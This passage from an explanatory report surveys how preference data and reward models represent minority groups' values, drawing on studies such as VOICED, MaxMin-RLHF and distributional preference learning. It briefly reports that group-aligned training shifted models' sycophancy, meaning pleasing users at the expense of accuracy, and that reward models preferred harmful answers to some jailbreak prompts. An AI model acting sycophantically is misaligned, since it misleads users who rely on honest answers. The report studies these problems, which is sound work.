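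The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Without any guesses it would be σ_Y²/n, so even unlimited guesses can only reduce it to 1 − ρ² times that value.

| Correlation between guesses and members' ratings | Variance that remains | Member ratings needed to match 200 without guesses | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 192 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 168 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 128 | 36% |
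| 0.8 | 36% | 72 | 64% |

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*, a name Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many machine-learning predictions. For an average like this one, their original method sets λ to 1, which can make the estimate less precise when the guesses are weak. If the guesses vary as much as the members' ratings do, the estimate's variance is 2(1 − ρ) times what it would be without the guesses. At a correlation of 0.4, using the guesses would raise the variance by 20%. Later versions avoid this by estimating the best λ from the data.

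VOICED suggests that using guesses from ordinary raters would save only a small share of member ratings. Cohen's kappa is close to the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels when both contain similar shares of each answer, so the share saved is roughly kappa squared. Guesses about general comments had kappas of 0.35 to 0.46, which would mean saving about 12 to 21% of member ratings. On abortion, Independents and Republicans had kappas of 0.15 and 0.18 when guessing for each other, which would mean saving 2 or 3%.

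The developer wouldn't need to ask outsiders to guess the members' ratings, because the formula works with anything that rises and falls with those ratings. Raters' own opinions would have worked about as well as guesses on the general comments and better on the comments about abortion.

Averaging is more useful here than it was on its own, because it reduces personal errors and so raises ρ. Suppose each rater's guesses correlate at 0.3 with the members' ratings and at 0.4 with any other rater's guesses. The average of five such raters correlates at about 0.42 with the members' ratings, which raises the saving from 9% to 17%. Adding more raters could not raise the correlation above 0.47, because raters share some of their mistakes.

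This method is better suited to checking a model than to training one. It can estimate how often a model's answers would suit G, but a reward model is trained on a label for each pair. A developer could use the 200 rated pairs to adjust every guess, for instance by making them all less traditional. But at a correlation of 0.4, even the best linear adjustment would leave 84% of the variation in members' ratings unexplained.

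The adjustment also has to come from questions on the same topic. If a developer learned from questions about Harm to add 0.97 points to raters' guesses about conservatives, the same adjustment for Authority would increase an overestimate from 0.53 points to 1.50. The developer would need a separate sample of members' ratings for each group and topic, and these savings would apply within each sample.

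Finally, the correction treats the members' ratings as the truth, so it can't make up for a sample of members who aren't typical of their group.

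## What errors about a group do to a model trained on the ratings

If a developer doesn't correct raters' guesses about a group, the model learns the raters' mistakes. Mistakes about a small group have little effect on a model that learns one set of preferences for everybody, because the group itself has little influence on that model. But a model that is supposed to serve the group separately learns those mistakes in full.

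### Absent, outvoted or misjudged

Preference data can misrepresent a minority when the raters include none of its members, when they include too few to affect the result, or when outsiders label on the group's behalf and guess wrong.

Suppose a religious community makes up a tenth of the population, and 95% of its members prefer answer B in the dementia case, while 60% of everyone else prefer A. If the raters include both groups in proportion to their size, A receives 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5% of the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward is then 0.18 higher than B's. Now suppose outsiders replace the community's raters and label on its behalf, and only 60% of their labels favour B.

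| Labels for the community | Choices that favour A, everyone pooled | A's lead in a pooled model | B's lead in a model for the community alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | No data |
| Members' own | 54.5% | 0.18 | 2.94 |
| Outsiders' guesses | 58% | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The pooled model favours A even with members' own labels, and A's lead of 0.18 doesn't show that a tenth of the population disagrees almost unanimously. Using outsiders' guesses instead removes about 60% of the small effect that the members' labels had.

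Pooling hides the outsiders' mistake because it multiplies the error by the community's share of the population. The outsiders' guesses are wrong by 35 percentage points, but the pooled figure moves by only 3.5. If a developer tested the pooled model on the whole population's real choices, it would predict 54.5% of them correctly, whichever labels it was trained on.

A small group can still change the result of a close question. If only 52% of everyone else preferred A, including the members' own labels would lower A's share to 47.3% and B would win, whereas using the outsiders' guesses instead would leave A with 50.8% and A would win.

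### A separate model learns the whole error

In a model trained for the community alone, the outsiders' guesses reduce B's lead from 2.94 to 0.41. How this changes the model's answers depends on the last step of training, which pushes the model towards higher rewards but penalises it for drifting from its starting point. If the penalty has strength β, the best trade-off between the two multiplies the model's starting odds of giving B rather than A by e^(lead/β). If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.5, it would give B 99.7% of the time with members' own labels. With the outsiders' guesses, it would give B only 69% of the time and otherwise give A, which only 5% of members want.

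A developer might try to protect the community within a single model by giving its labels as much weight as everyone else's. B would lead by 0.73 if the labels came from members, but A and B would tie if they came from outsiders, because the extra weight would also apply to the outsiders' mistake. Extra weight helps when a community is outvoted, but it can make wrong guesses about that community more harmful.

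The outsiders could produce labels like these without believing that the community is divided. If they recorded the wrong answer at random for 30% of members, 68% of the labels would favour B, and its lead would be 0.75. A kappa of 0.4 implies about that error rate when both answers are equally common, and raters in VOICED reached about that kappa on general comments. Random mistakes weaken a preference but don't reverse it as long as raters are right more than half the time, whereas a stereotype that most raters share can reverse it.

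### When outsiders exaggerate

Participants in Graham and colleagues' study guessed that the moral gap between liberals and conservatives was about 2.5 times its real size. Suppose outsiders exaggerate gaps in percentage support by the same factor. Support for B is 40% among everyone else. If it is 60% in the community, the real gap is 20 points, but outsiders would estimate 50, so 90% of their labels would favour B. The table shows the effect on a model for the community alone, again with β at 0.5.

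| Members who prefer B | Outsiders' labels for B | B's lead, members' labels | B's lead, outsiders' labels | Answers that favour B, members' labels | Answers that favour B, outsiders' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 69% | 99% |
| 45% | 52.5% | −0.20 | 0.10 | 40% | 55% |

In the first row, the model exaggerates how much the community agrees. Although 40% of members prefer A, the model would give it about once in 80 answers, instead of three times in ten. This makes the model worse for the members who prefer A, but a test that measured only how often it gave the majority's answer would show an improvement.

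In the second row, most members prefer A, but the share who do is slightly smaller than in the rest of the population. The outsiders know the direction of that difference but still get the verdict wrong. On this question, exaggerating the difference by a factor of 2.5 would reverse the verdict whenever the real difference was between 4 and 10 points.

Outsiders can exaggerate a community's agreement even if they know the community perfectly. If 60% of members prefer answer B and a developer asks which answer most members would prefer, every well-informed rater will say B. All the labels then favour B, and the reward model learns that the community is unanimous. To avoid this, the developer could ask raters for a percentage, or ask each rater to predict the choice of a particular member picked at random.

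### Pooling works like an election

Training data often leave out differences between raters, such as their religion, whether they have nursed a parent, or how they understood the question. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences *hidden context*. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by the voting rule known as Borda count, which scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred when raters compare it with each of the others. The proof assumes that the developer compares randomly chosen pairs, has unlimited data and lets the reward model give any answer any score.

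This is majority rule when there are two answers, but with three it can give a different result from majority rule. Suppose answer C is a clumsier version of B, also in favour of the care home, and 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
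| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

In this case, pooling the ratings happens to favour the minority. Although 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C, the reward model ranks B first because B wins every comparison with C.

Now suppose outsiders label for the 40%. They know that this group likes B best, but they wrongly assume that it would choose A over the clumsy C. A then beats C every time, its Borda count rises to 80%, and the reward model ranks it above B. The outsiders' only mistake was about A and C, but it put A ahead of B. A developer that checked their labels for A against B would have found no errors.

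Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this may give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Misreporting would be harder to detect in vicarious ratings, since nobody expects those ratings to match the rater's own views.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. Suppose reading about the grant lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 point and raises it for the other 20% by 10 points.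 Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but in 80% of comparisons users prefer the answer that leaves it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. So even if raters guessed perfectly which answer a minority prefers, their comparisons would not show how badly the other answer would hurt it. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings can also be dangerous, because it favours the people with the most extreme preferences.

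### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version estimates an average and a variance for each answer, and is trained so that a reward drawn at random from the preferred answer's range is likely to exceed one drawn from the other's. The pattern across many pairs of answers can show whether raters are all undecided or sharply divided, which a single pair can't.

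Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward models had no information about which criterion the raters had used. For each model, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in rewards came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. The share was 89% for the model trained only on helpfulness ratings, 77% for the one trained only on harmlessness ratings, and 53% for the one trained on both. A developer can use a drop like this to detect a conflict in its data that nobody recorded.

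The ranges can also make a model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving one. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead scored each answer near the bottom of its range, so that answers some raters would strongly object to scored badly. One version of their method reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

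Scoring answers this way could protect a minority that strongly dislikes what the majority wants, but only if its dislike is in the data. In the example of the religious community, real support for A is 60% among everyone else and 5% in the community, a gap of 55 points. The outsiders' guesses reduce the gap to 20 points. The variance between the groups is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls by 87%, and the method would show a severe disagreement as a mild one. If outsiders exaggerated the difference, the method would overstate the conflict. The method also can't distinguish a clash of values from careless rating, because both are hidden context.

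Other methods keep track of who gave each rating. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses the structure of raters' demographic groups to predict individual scores, and measures success by how close the predictions are to the actual scores. If those scores were raters' guesses at how another group would answer, a model that exactly reproduced the raters' stereotypes of that group would get a perfect result.

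### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues tried to stop majorities from outvoting minorities. To measure the problem first, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and varied the ratio between the groups in the training data. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
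|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

Most of the damage occurred as soon as one group outnumbered the other by 2:1. At that ratio, the reward model's predictions for the minority became no better than chance. A developer who tested the model on users in the same proportions as the training data would have seen the same accuracy at 10:1 as at 1:1. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward must fit some groups badly. The minimum mismatch grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

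Their remedy first sorts raters into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. With the simulated users, four rounds were enough to sort everyone correctly. Once the raters are sorted, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to serve that group better.

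In one comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the trained models' answers against the original model's, by each group's tastes. After ordinary training on the 10:1 data, the new answers won 55% of the time for the majority and 45% for the minority. After training with the new method, they won 58% and 60%. Ordinary training on equal numbers from both groups reached only 52% for the group that had been the minority. These figures come from 50 test prompts and imaginary users, so they are evidence that the method can work, but not of how much it would help real minorities.

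The sorting step doesn't need demographic labels, so a developer could use it to find dissenters they hadn't thought to look for. But it can only group raters by the labels they give. If those labels are vicarious, it may cluster raters who share an idea of a group rather than raters who share the group's values. In VOICED, Republicans and Independents largely agreed about which abortion comments would offend Democrats, but they were wrong, so sorting might have put them in one cluster because of their shared mistake.

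The second step has to compare rewards between groups, but raters' comparisons of answers show only the differences between rewards within each group. In the example of the religious community, leaving out the penalty for drifting, the developer might set the reward of each group's preferred answer to zero. Everyone else then loses 0.41 when the model gives B, and the community loses 2.94 when it gives A. A rule that maximizes the worse-off group's average reward has the model give B 88% of the time. If the developer instead sets the reward of each group's less preferred answer to zero, the same rule has the model give B only 12% of the time, and the developer can't tell from the ratings which zero is right.

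Whichever scale the developer picks, the method protects the group that the labels describe. With the outsiders' guesses, both groups have a lead of 0.41 for their preferred answer, and the model would give B half the time. On the first scale, the community loses much of its protection. If outsiders exaggerate a real 60% to 90%, the model gives B 84% of the time on that scale instead of 50%, so everyone else gets their preferred answer less often because of a demand that the community doesn't have.

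### Changing who rates

Between March and September 2025, Ali and colleagues trained seven open language models on the ratings from their study, in which raters disagreed widely about the toxicity of answers on gender. They trained separate versions on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each was emotionally aware.

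Versions of the model trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by about 5 percentage points, and so did training on white instead of Black participants' ratings. All three differences were statistically significant, but none extended to the other quality. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's, for instance, didn't change emotional awareness.

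The choice of raters changed the models, at least slightly. Ali and colleagues didn't ask the groups to judge the results, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on a group's ratings served that group better. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals and white participants had. Models trained on the first two groups' ratings may have scored lower because those raters saw less need for change, or because they value something that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't reflect. Two human experts assessed 50 answers to check the scoring, and they agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time.

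### Changing how disagreement is combined

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the raters the same and changed what they did when raters disagreed about toxicity. About three people had rated each answer on a five-point scale.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score, compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
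| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Training models on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training them on only the most common rating for each item. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the comparison is not quite fair because the models had 5,475 labels to learn from with every rating and at most 1,761 with only the most common ones. There were even fewer unanimous answers, probably about 260.

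Averaging is a better comparison, because it also leaves one label per answer. It reduced toxicity 45% more than taking the most common rating, so the amount of data can't explain the whole difference. Ties may explain some of it, because three raters choosing from five possible scores often all differ, and the researchers then picked one of the three ratings at random. Those random choices would also explain why the most common rating did little better than a random one.

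Changing how the ratings were combined had a larger effect than changing the raters. The gap between keeping every rating and taking the most common one was 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 gap between women's and men's ratings. A developer could therefore recruit representative raters but lose much of the benefit when combining their answers. However, lower toxicity is only one goal, and the experiment didn't measure whether people with minority views preferred the resulting models.

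### Training on a group's most common answers

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained models for 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Their data came from Pew Research Center surveys, in which people answered for themselves. The researchers rewrote the survey questions as chat messages and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. They trained four language models to prefer the reply arguing for the group's most common answer over the other replies, then tested the models on 265 new questions.

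After training, every group's models were better at choosing that group's most common answer, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on all five characteristics. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. Models matched Democrats better than Republicans before training, and the gap roughly doubled. They also matched men better than women at first, but the match for women improved about three times as much and ended up higher. Groups compared with each other had the same number of training pairs, so some benefited more than others from the same amount of accurate data.

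On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the untrained models chose the target group's answer 29% of the time and another group's equally often. After DPO training, they chose the target group's answer 41% of the time and another group's 28%. Merely telling a model which group to represent produced figures of 30% and 28%. So training taught the models something specific to each group, though they still missed most of the group's answers.

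The method can turn a group into a caricature even though the survey answers are real. A question on which 51% of a group agree produces the same training pairs as one on which 95% do. Zhao and colleagues also trained the models only on questions where the most common answer differed between at least two of the groups they were comparing. They don't claim that the models reproduce disagreement within groups.

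Training also affected behaviour unrelated to the survey questions. Zhao and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or honest criticism. For example, they asked the models factual questions while suggesting wrong answers, and showed them posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. None of these tests told the model which group the user belonged to. Sycophancy still changed differently depending on the group a model had been trained for, with some measures rising while others fell. Mistakes about a group's opinions might therefore also affect how a model treats that group's members on other subjects, though this experiment didn't test that.

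### Training on vicarious ratings

Neither of these experiments used vicarious ratings, since Ali and colleagues' participants and Pew's survey respondents gave their own views. Weerasooriya and colleagues collected vicarious labels for VOICED but didn't train a model on them. They call teaching a model to predict such labels a challenge for future work.

In the closest test, Suvarna and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on labels for posts about minorities, and it did only slightly worse with outsiders' labels than with members'. But the same labelling errors could affect a chatbot more, because it writes new answers instead of classifying existing posts, and training moves it towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

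To measure how outsiders' errors about a group affect a model, a developer could train one chatbot on members' ratings of pairs of answers and another on outsiders' guesses at those ratings. Members of the group would then compare the two chatbots without knowing which was which. A third chatbot, trained on the outsiders' own opinions of the answers, would show whether asking them to guess had helped.

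## Whether models predict a group's values better than people do

A developer can use a model instead of people to predict what a group would prefer. A *fitted* model, such as jury learning, learns from members' own ratings and predicts the ones they haven't given. A *prompted* model is an ordinary language model told to answer as, say, a 70-year-old Catholic woman. Prompting is much cheaper because it requires no ratings from the group, but the answers depend on what the model learned about Catholics, women and 70-year-olds in its general training.

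### People and models on the same questions

Prompted models have done best on everyday manners. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans, who scored from 0 to 9 how appropriate an act is in a particular place, such as crying on a bus. They asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for each of 555 combinations of act and place. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

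The participants gave their own ratings, though, rather than guessing the average. The models therefore beat a single person's own rating as an estimate of that average. Developers can ask several people, and a panel's average rating would have been much harder to beat. About 40 people rated each combination, and the average typically had a standard error of 0.32 points, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The average of ten people's ratings would therefore typically be off by about 0.6 points.

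GPT-4.5 also made some large mistakes, such as rating the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.73 when the participants' average was 6.43. Different models' errors were correlated, so a developer couldn't remove them by averaging several models, just as averaging raters doesn't remove a stereotype they share. The models only had to predict the average American's ratings, so the result doesn't show how well they would predict those of a particular group.

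In one study, people judged the positions of political parties better than language models did. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used a long-running American election survey that asks people to place themselves and the two main parties on a scale, for example from 1 (government health insurance) to 7 (private insurance). They asked several models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, to place the parties too. The models exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did.

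Jeoung and colleagues describe this kind of exaggeration with a formula:

guess for Republicans = (1 + γ) × Republicans' real average − γ × Democrats' real average

If the real averages are 5 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats, and γ is 0.5, the guess for Republicans is 6. Swapping the parties in the formula gives 2 for Democrats, so the gap doubles from 2 points to 4. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ. Graham and colleagues' participants estimated a moral gap between liberals and conservatives about 2.5 times the real one, which implies a γ of roughly 0.75.

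Warning the models about stereotyping reduced the exaggeration but didn't eliminate it. Some of the exaggeration may not have been a mistake, because the survey asks where each party stands, while the researchers compared the answers with where the party's supporters place themselves. A party can take a more extreme position than its voters. This mismatch affects people's guesses as well as the models', but a model trained on many party documents might be more likely to answer with the party's official position.

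In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five open models about stereotypes of 50 groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and groups such as white heterosexual men more positively. The researchers compared the models with human raters' stereotypes, not with what members of the groups value, so the result doesn't show whether models or people would predict those values better.

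None of these comparisons asked people and models to predict how members of a minority would rank conflicting moral concerns, as in the dementia case. The models that Strimling and colleagues tested also date from 2025, and most of those in Jeoung and colleagues' study are older. A fair comparison would give current models and human outsiders the same pairs of answers and the same information about the group, then score both against members' own choices and against the outsiders' own-view baseline.

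### Why a model may learn the outsider's picture

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether prompted models sound more like a group's members or like outsiders imitating them. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined someone with a different identity would. The questions were about what life is like with that identity, views on political issues such as immigration, and whether certain messages are toxic. The researchers then told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer as someone with each identity, and collected 100 answers per question.

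Wang and colleagues compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each model answer, they measured the distance to the closest answer from a group member and to the closest imitation by an outsider. They also used five other measures, such as how many words two answers share.

On the question about life in America, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Political issues gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to the imitations in more than half of these for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but in only 15 for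 white people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might expect blindness to shape someone's view of immigration in this way, but a blind person may have no reason to mention it.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the text that models learn from. A blind woman who writes about immigration online rarely mentions that she is blind, so a model can't connect her opinion with her blindness. The words "blind person" appear mainly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors, so a model prompted with those words produces similar text. White people rarely mention their race either, which may be why the models' answers about being white were so close to outsiders' imitations.

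An experiment with names supports this explanation. Text often appears next to its author's name, so a name should lead the model towards text by members of a group. When the researchers used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", the model's answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though there were exceptions. The method is less useful for identities that names don't reveal, such as most disabilities.

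On the toxicity question, which is closest to what raters do, models' answers were no closer to outsiders' answers than to members'. Wang and colleagues attribute this to identity having little effect on the answers. The result doesn't show that prompted models are safe for rating work in general, because raters may face questions on which groups differ more.

The study also doesn't show that models are worse than human outsiders. If members' answers are at 0 on a line, outsiders' imitations at 10 and the model's answers at 6, the model's answers are closer to the imitations than to the members' answers, but they are closer to the members' answers than the imitations are.

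### Too little variety, or too much difference

Wang and colleagues found that the models' answers were also less varied than group members' answers, for almost every identity and on almost every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on a scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while participants' accounts differed, and one participant used both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's output more random didn't fix this, because the text became nonsense before it was as varied in meaning as people's answers.

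Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found the same flattening when GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 answered questions about abortion and unauthorized immigrants on behalf of various American groups. They suggest that this happens because training rewards models for being right as often as possible, which favors always giving a group's most common answer. If 70% of a group prefers answer A, a model that always gives A will match a randomly chosen member 70% of the time, compared with 58% for one that gives A 70% of the time.

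This explanation fits the later stages of training better than the first. When a model first learns to predict text, it gets the best average score under the usual scoring rule by matching the real proportions, so it would score badly if it gave A a 100% chance. Later training can reward it for always giving the most popular answer. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that the GPT models' flatness comes from the training that makes them follow people's preferences.

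Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*When Synthetic Users Fail*, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with two Llama models. They gave each model the characteristics of real survey participants, such as age, education and political views, and asked how that person would answer. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers a single characteristic explained. For political views, 0% would mean that knowing them doesn't help predict a person's answer, and 100% would mean that knowing them is enough to predict it exactly.

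Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. A simplified case with two equally large groups and a yes-or-no question shows what such figures mean:

| | Yes in group 1 | Yes in group 2 | Gap | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
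| Real people | 66% | 34% | 32 points | 10% |
| A model that exaggerates | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 64% |
| A model that always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |

The last row shows that the same error can both flatten groups and exaggerate the differences between them. A model that ignores the minority in each group removes all disagreement within the groups, which makes them look further apart than they are. In the middle row, the share of group 1 that dissents falls from 34% to 10%, so someone who wanted to hear from dissenters would find few.

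Gender roles and banks are among the most extreme examples. When models gave a single answer per person, the explained share was typically 3 to 8 percentage points too high on American questions and 3 to 14 points too high on questions about values in 63 countries. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. These exaggerations can still change decisions. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find which group held an attitude most strongly, the result was wrong in 50 to 72% of cases. A developer who used them to find the communities that care most about family duty could easily pick the wrong ones.

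### When identity makes almost no difference

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving nearly the same answer for every group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, descriptions such as "Asian" and "Hindu" and compared its predictions with real American survey answers. Replacing the whole identity brought the predictions only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with an error of about 0.37. In one example, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points, but changing the identity moved the prediction by only 1.7 points. In a version trained to follow instructions, replacing the identity moved predictions by 3.9% of their error.

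The model contained information about how the groups differ. Robbani examined its internal calculations and found places where groups with similar opinions had similar representations. A simple statistical model using the representations from one of these places predicted the survey answers 21 to 31% more accurately than the language model's own output. However, the average of *other* groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. For groups defined by age and party, this average had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best prediction from the internal representations and about 0.300 for the model's own answers. Similarly, VOICED found that human raters' own views often matched another group's views at least as well as their guesses about that group did.

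These results show why a developer should check whether changing the group in a prompt changes the model's answers, and in the right direction. They don't show that a leading model would ignore identity, because Mistral-7B is far less capable than current models.

### Asking for percentages

A model can show too little variety in a group's opinions or too much, depending on how a developer words the request. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared two ways of getting a group's opinion from the same model. One had the model answer a survey question as a typical member of the group and measured how likely it was to choose each option. The other asked it to state what percentage of the group would choose each option.

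On questions from the World Values Survey, real answers had an average spread of 0.766, on a measure that is higher when opinion is more evenly divided. When three open models answered as a member of a group, the spread was only 0.17 to 0.51. When they stated percentages for the group instead, it was 0.83 to 0.87, and the percentages were closer to the real ones overall. But on 37% of the questions, the option a model said was most popular in the group was not the one it was most likely to choose as a member. A developer who tests a model by asking for percentages therefore hasn't tested how it chooses between answers A and B.

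A model can also score well without knowing a group's values. One of the models, OLMo, stated percentages without being told to represent any country. Of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, Mongolia was one of the closest matches. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so nearly even percentages would match them well without any knowledge of Mongolia.

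*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found that asking a model for percentages generally predicts political opinion better than having it simulate individuals one at a time. But the percentages overstated the differences among members of ideological groups, especially liberals. A developer who has read that models understate such differences might adjust these estimates in the wrong direction.

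### What a few hundred real answers are worth

If a developer already has survey answers from a group, a language model may add little. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a lookup table, which predicts that a person will give the most common answer among people with similar characteristics. On American questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best language model tied with it. A standard statistical method fitted to the same data reached 62.2%. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table predicted 38.8% of answers correctly and the best language model about 28%.

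The models did much better at predicting how a whole population divides, especially when Chen and colleagues asked them for percentages. But accurate totals can hide large errors about groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

The lookup table had an advantage, since it used thousands of real answers to the very questions it was predicting. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, measured how many answers it takes to catch up with a prompted model. They tested several language models and a fitted method called a random forest, which combines many simple decision rules, on 30 yes-or-no questions from the World Values Survey:

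| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best prompted models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 71% |
| Random forest fitted to 1% of the survey | 71.6% |
| Random forest fitted to 5% | 73.4% |
| Random forest fitted to 95% | 74.9% |

One per cent of the survey is about 940 people, or roughly 15 in each of its 64 countries. For a developer with no survey, getting the equivalent of 940 people's answers from a prompt is useful. A prompted model can also respond to a new question immediately, while the random forest first needs people's answers to that question. Newer language models might raise the number of people needed to match them, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that real answers are still needed.

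Prompted models may also be least accurate for the groups a developer most needs help with. In Sinacola and colleagues' tests of smaller models, accuracy was 66% for Roman Catholics but 56% for Buddhists and 55% for Muslims, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Part of this gap could arise because some groups are more divided, which makes them harder for anyone to predict. But a version of Llama 3 without the usual content restrictions did better than the standard version for every group tested, by about 5 percentage points on average. The restrictions may have kept the standard version from giving answers that many people would give.

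### Dissenters in models fitted to people's ratings

Fitted models avoid some of these problems because they are based on what members said. But even a model that predicts each rater separately, as jury learning does, may be much less accurate for some raters than for others.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods on 46 datasets of English texts that people had rated for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. "Perspectivist" methods try to predict each person's rating instead of a single correct label. The methods tested used only the texts and raters' past ratings, not raters' demographic groups. The researchers calculated how often each rater's ratings differed from other people's ratings of the same texts, then checked whether the methods made larger errors for raters who disagreed with others more.

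Predictions were less accurate for raters who disagreed more. The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the square of the scale's range. This error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 4, that adds 0.4 to the squared difference. If predictions for a typical rater are off by about 1 point, those for a rater whose disagreement is one standard deviation higher would be off by about 1.2.

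This is partly unavoidable, because such methods fill in missing ratings by learning from people who rate similarly, and fewer people rate like a dissenter. Some apparent dissenters may also have been careless raters. Lowmanstone and colleagues measured disagreement with everyone in a dataset, not with a rater's own group, so a member of a small religious community could count as a dissenter even if she agrees with everyone else in it.

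Surprisingly, the methods were not significantly better for people who had given more ratings, so a developer can't assume that a dissenter who rated many texts will be well represented. However, the researchers compared different raters and didn't test the effect of getting more ratings from the same person, so collecting more from each dissenter might still help.

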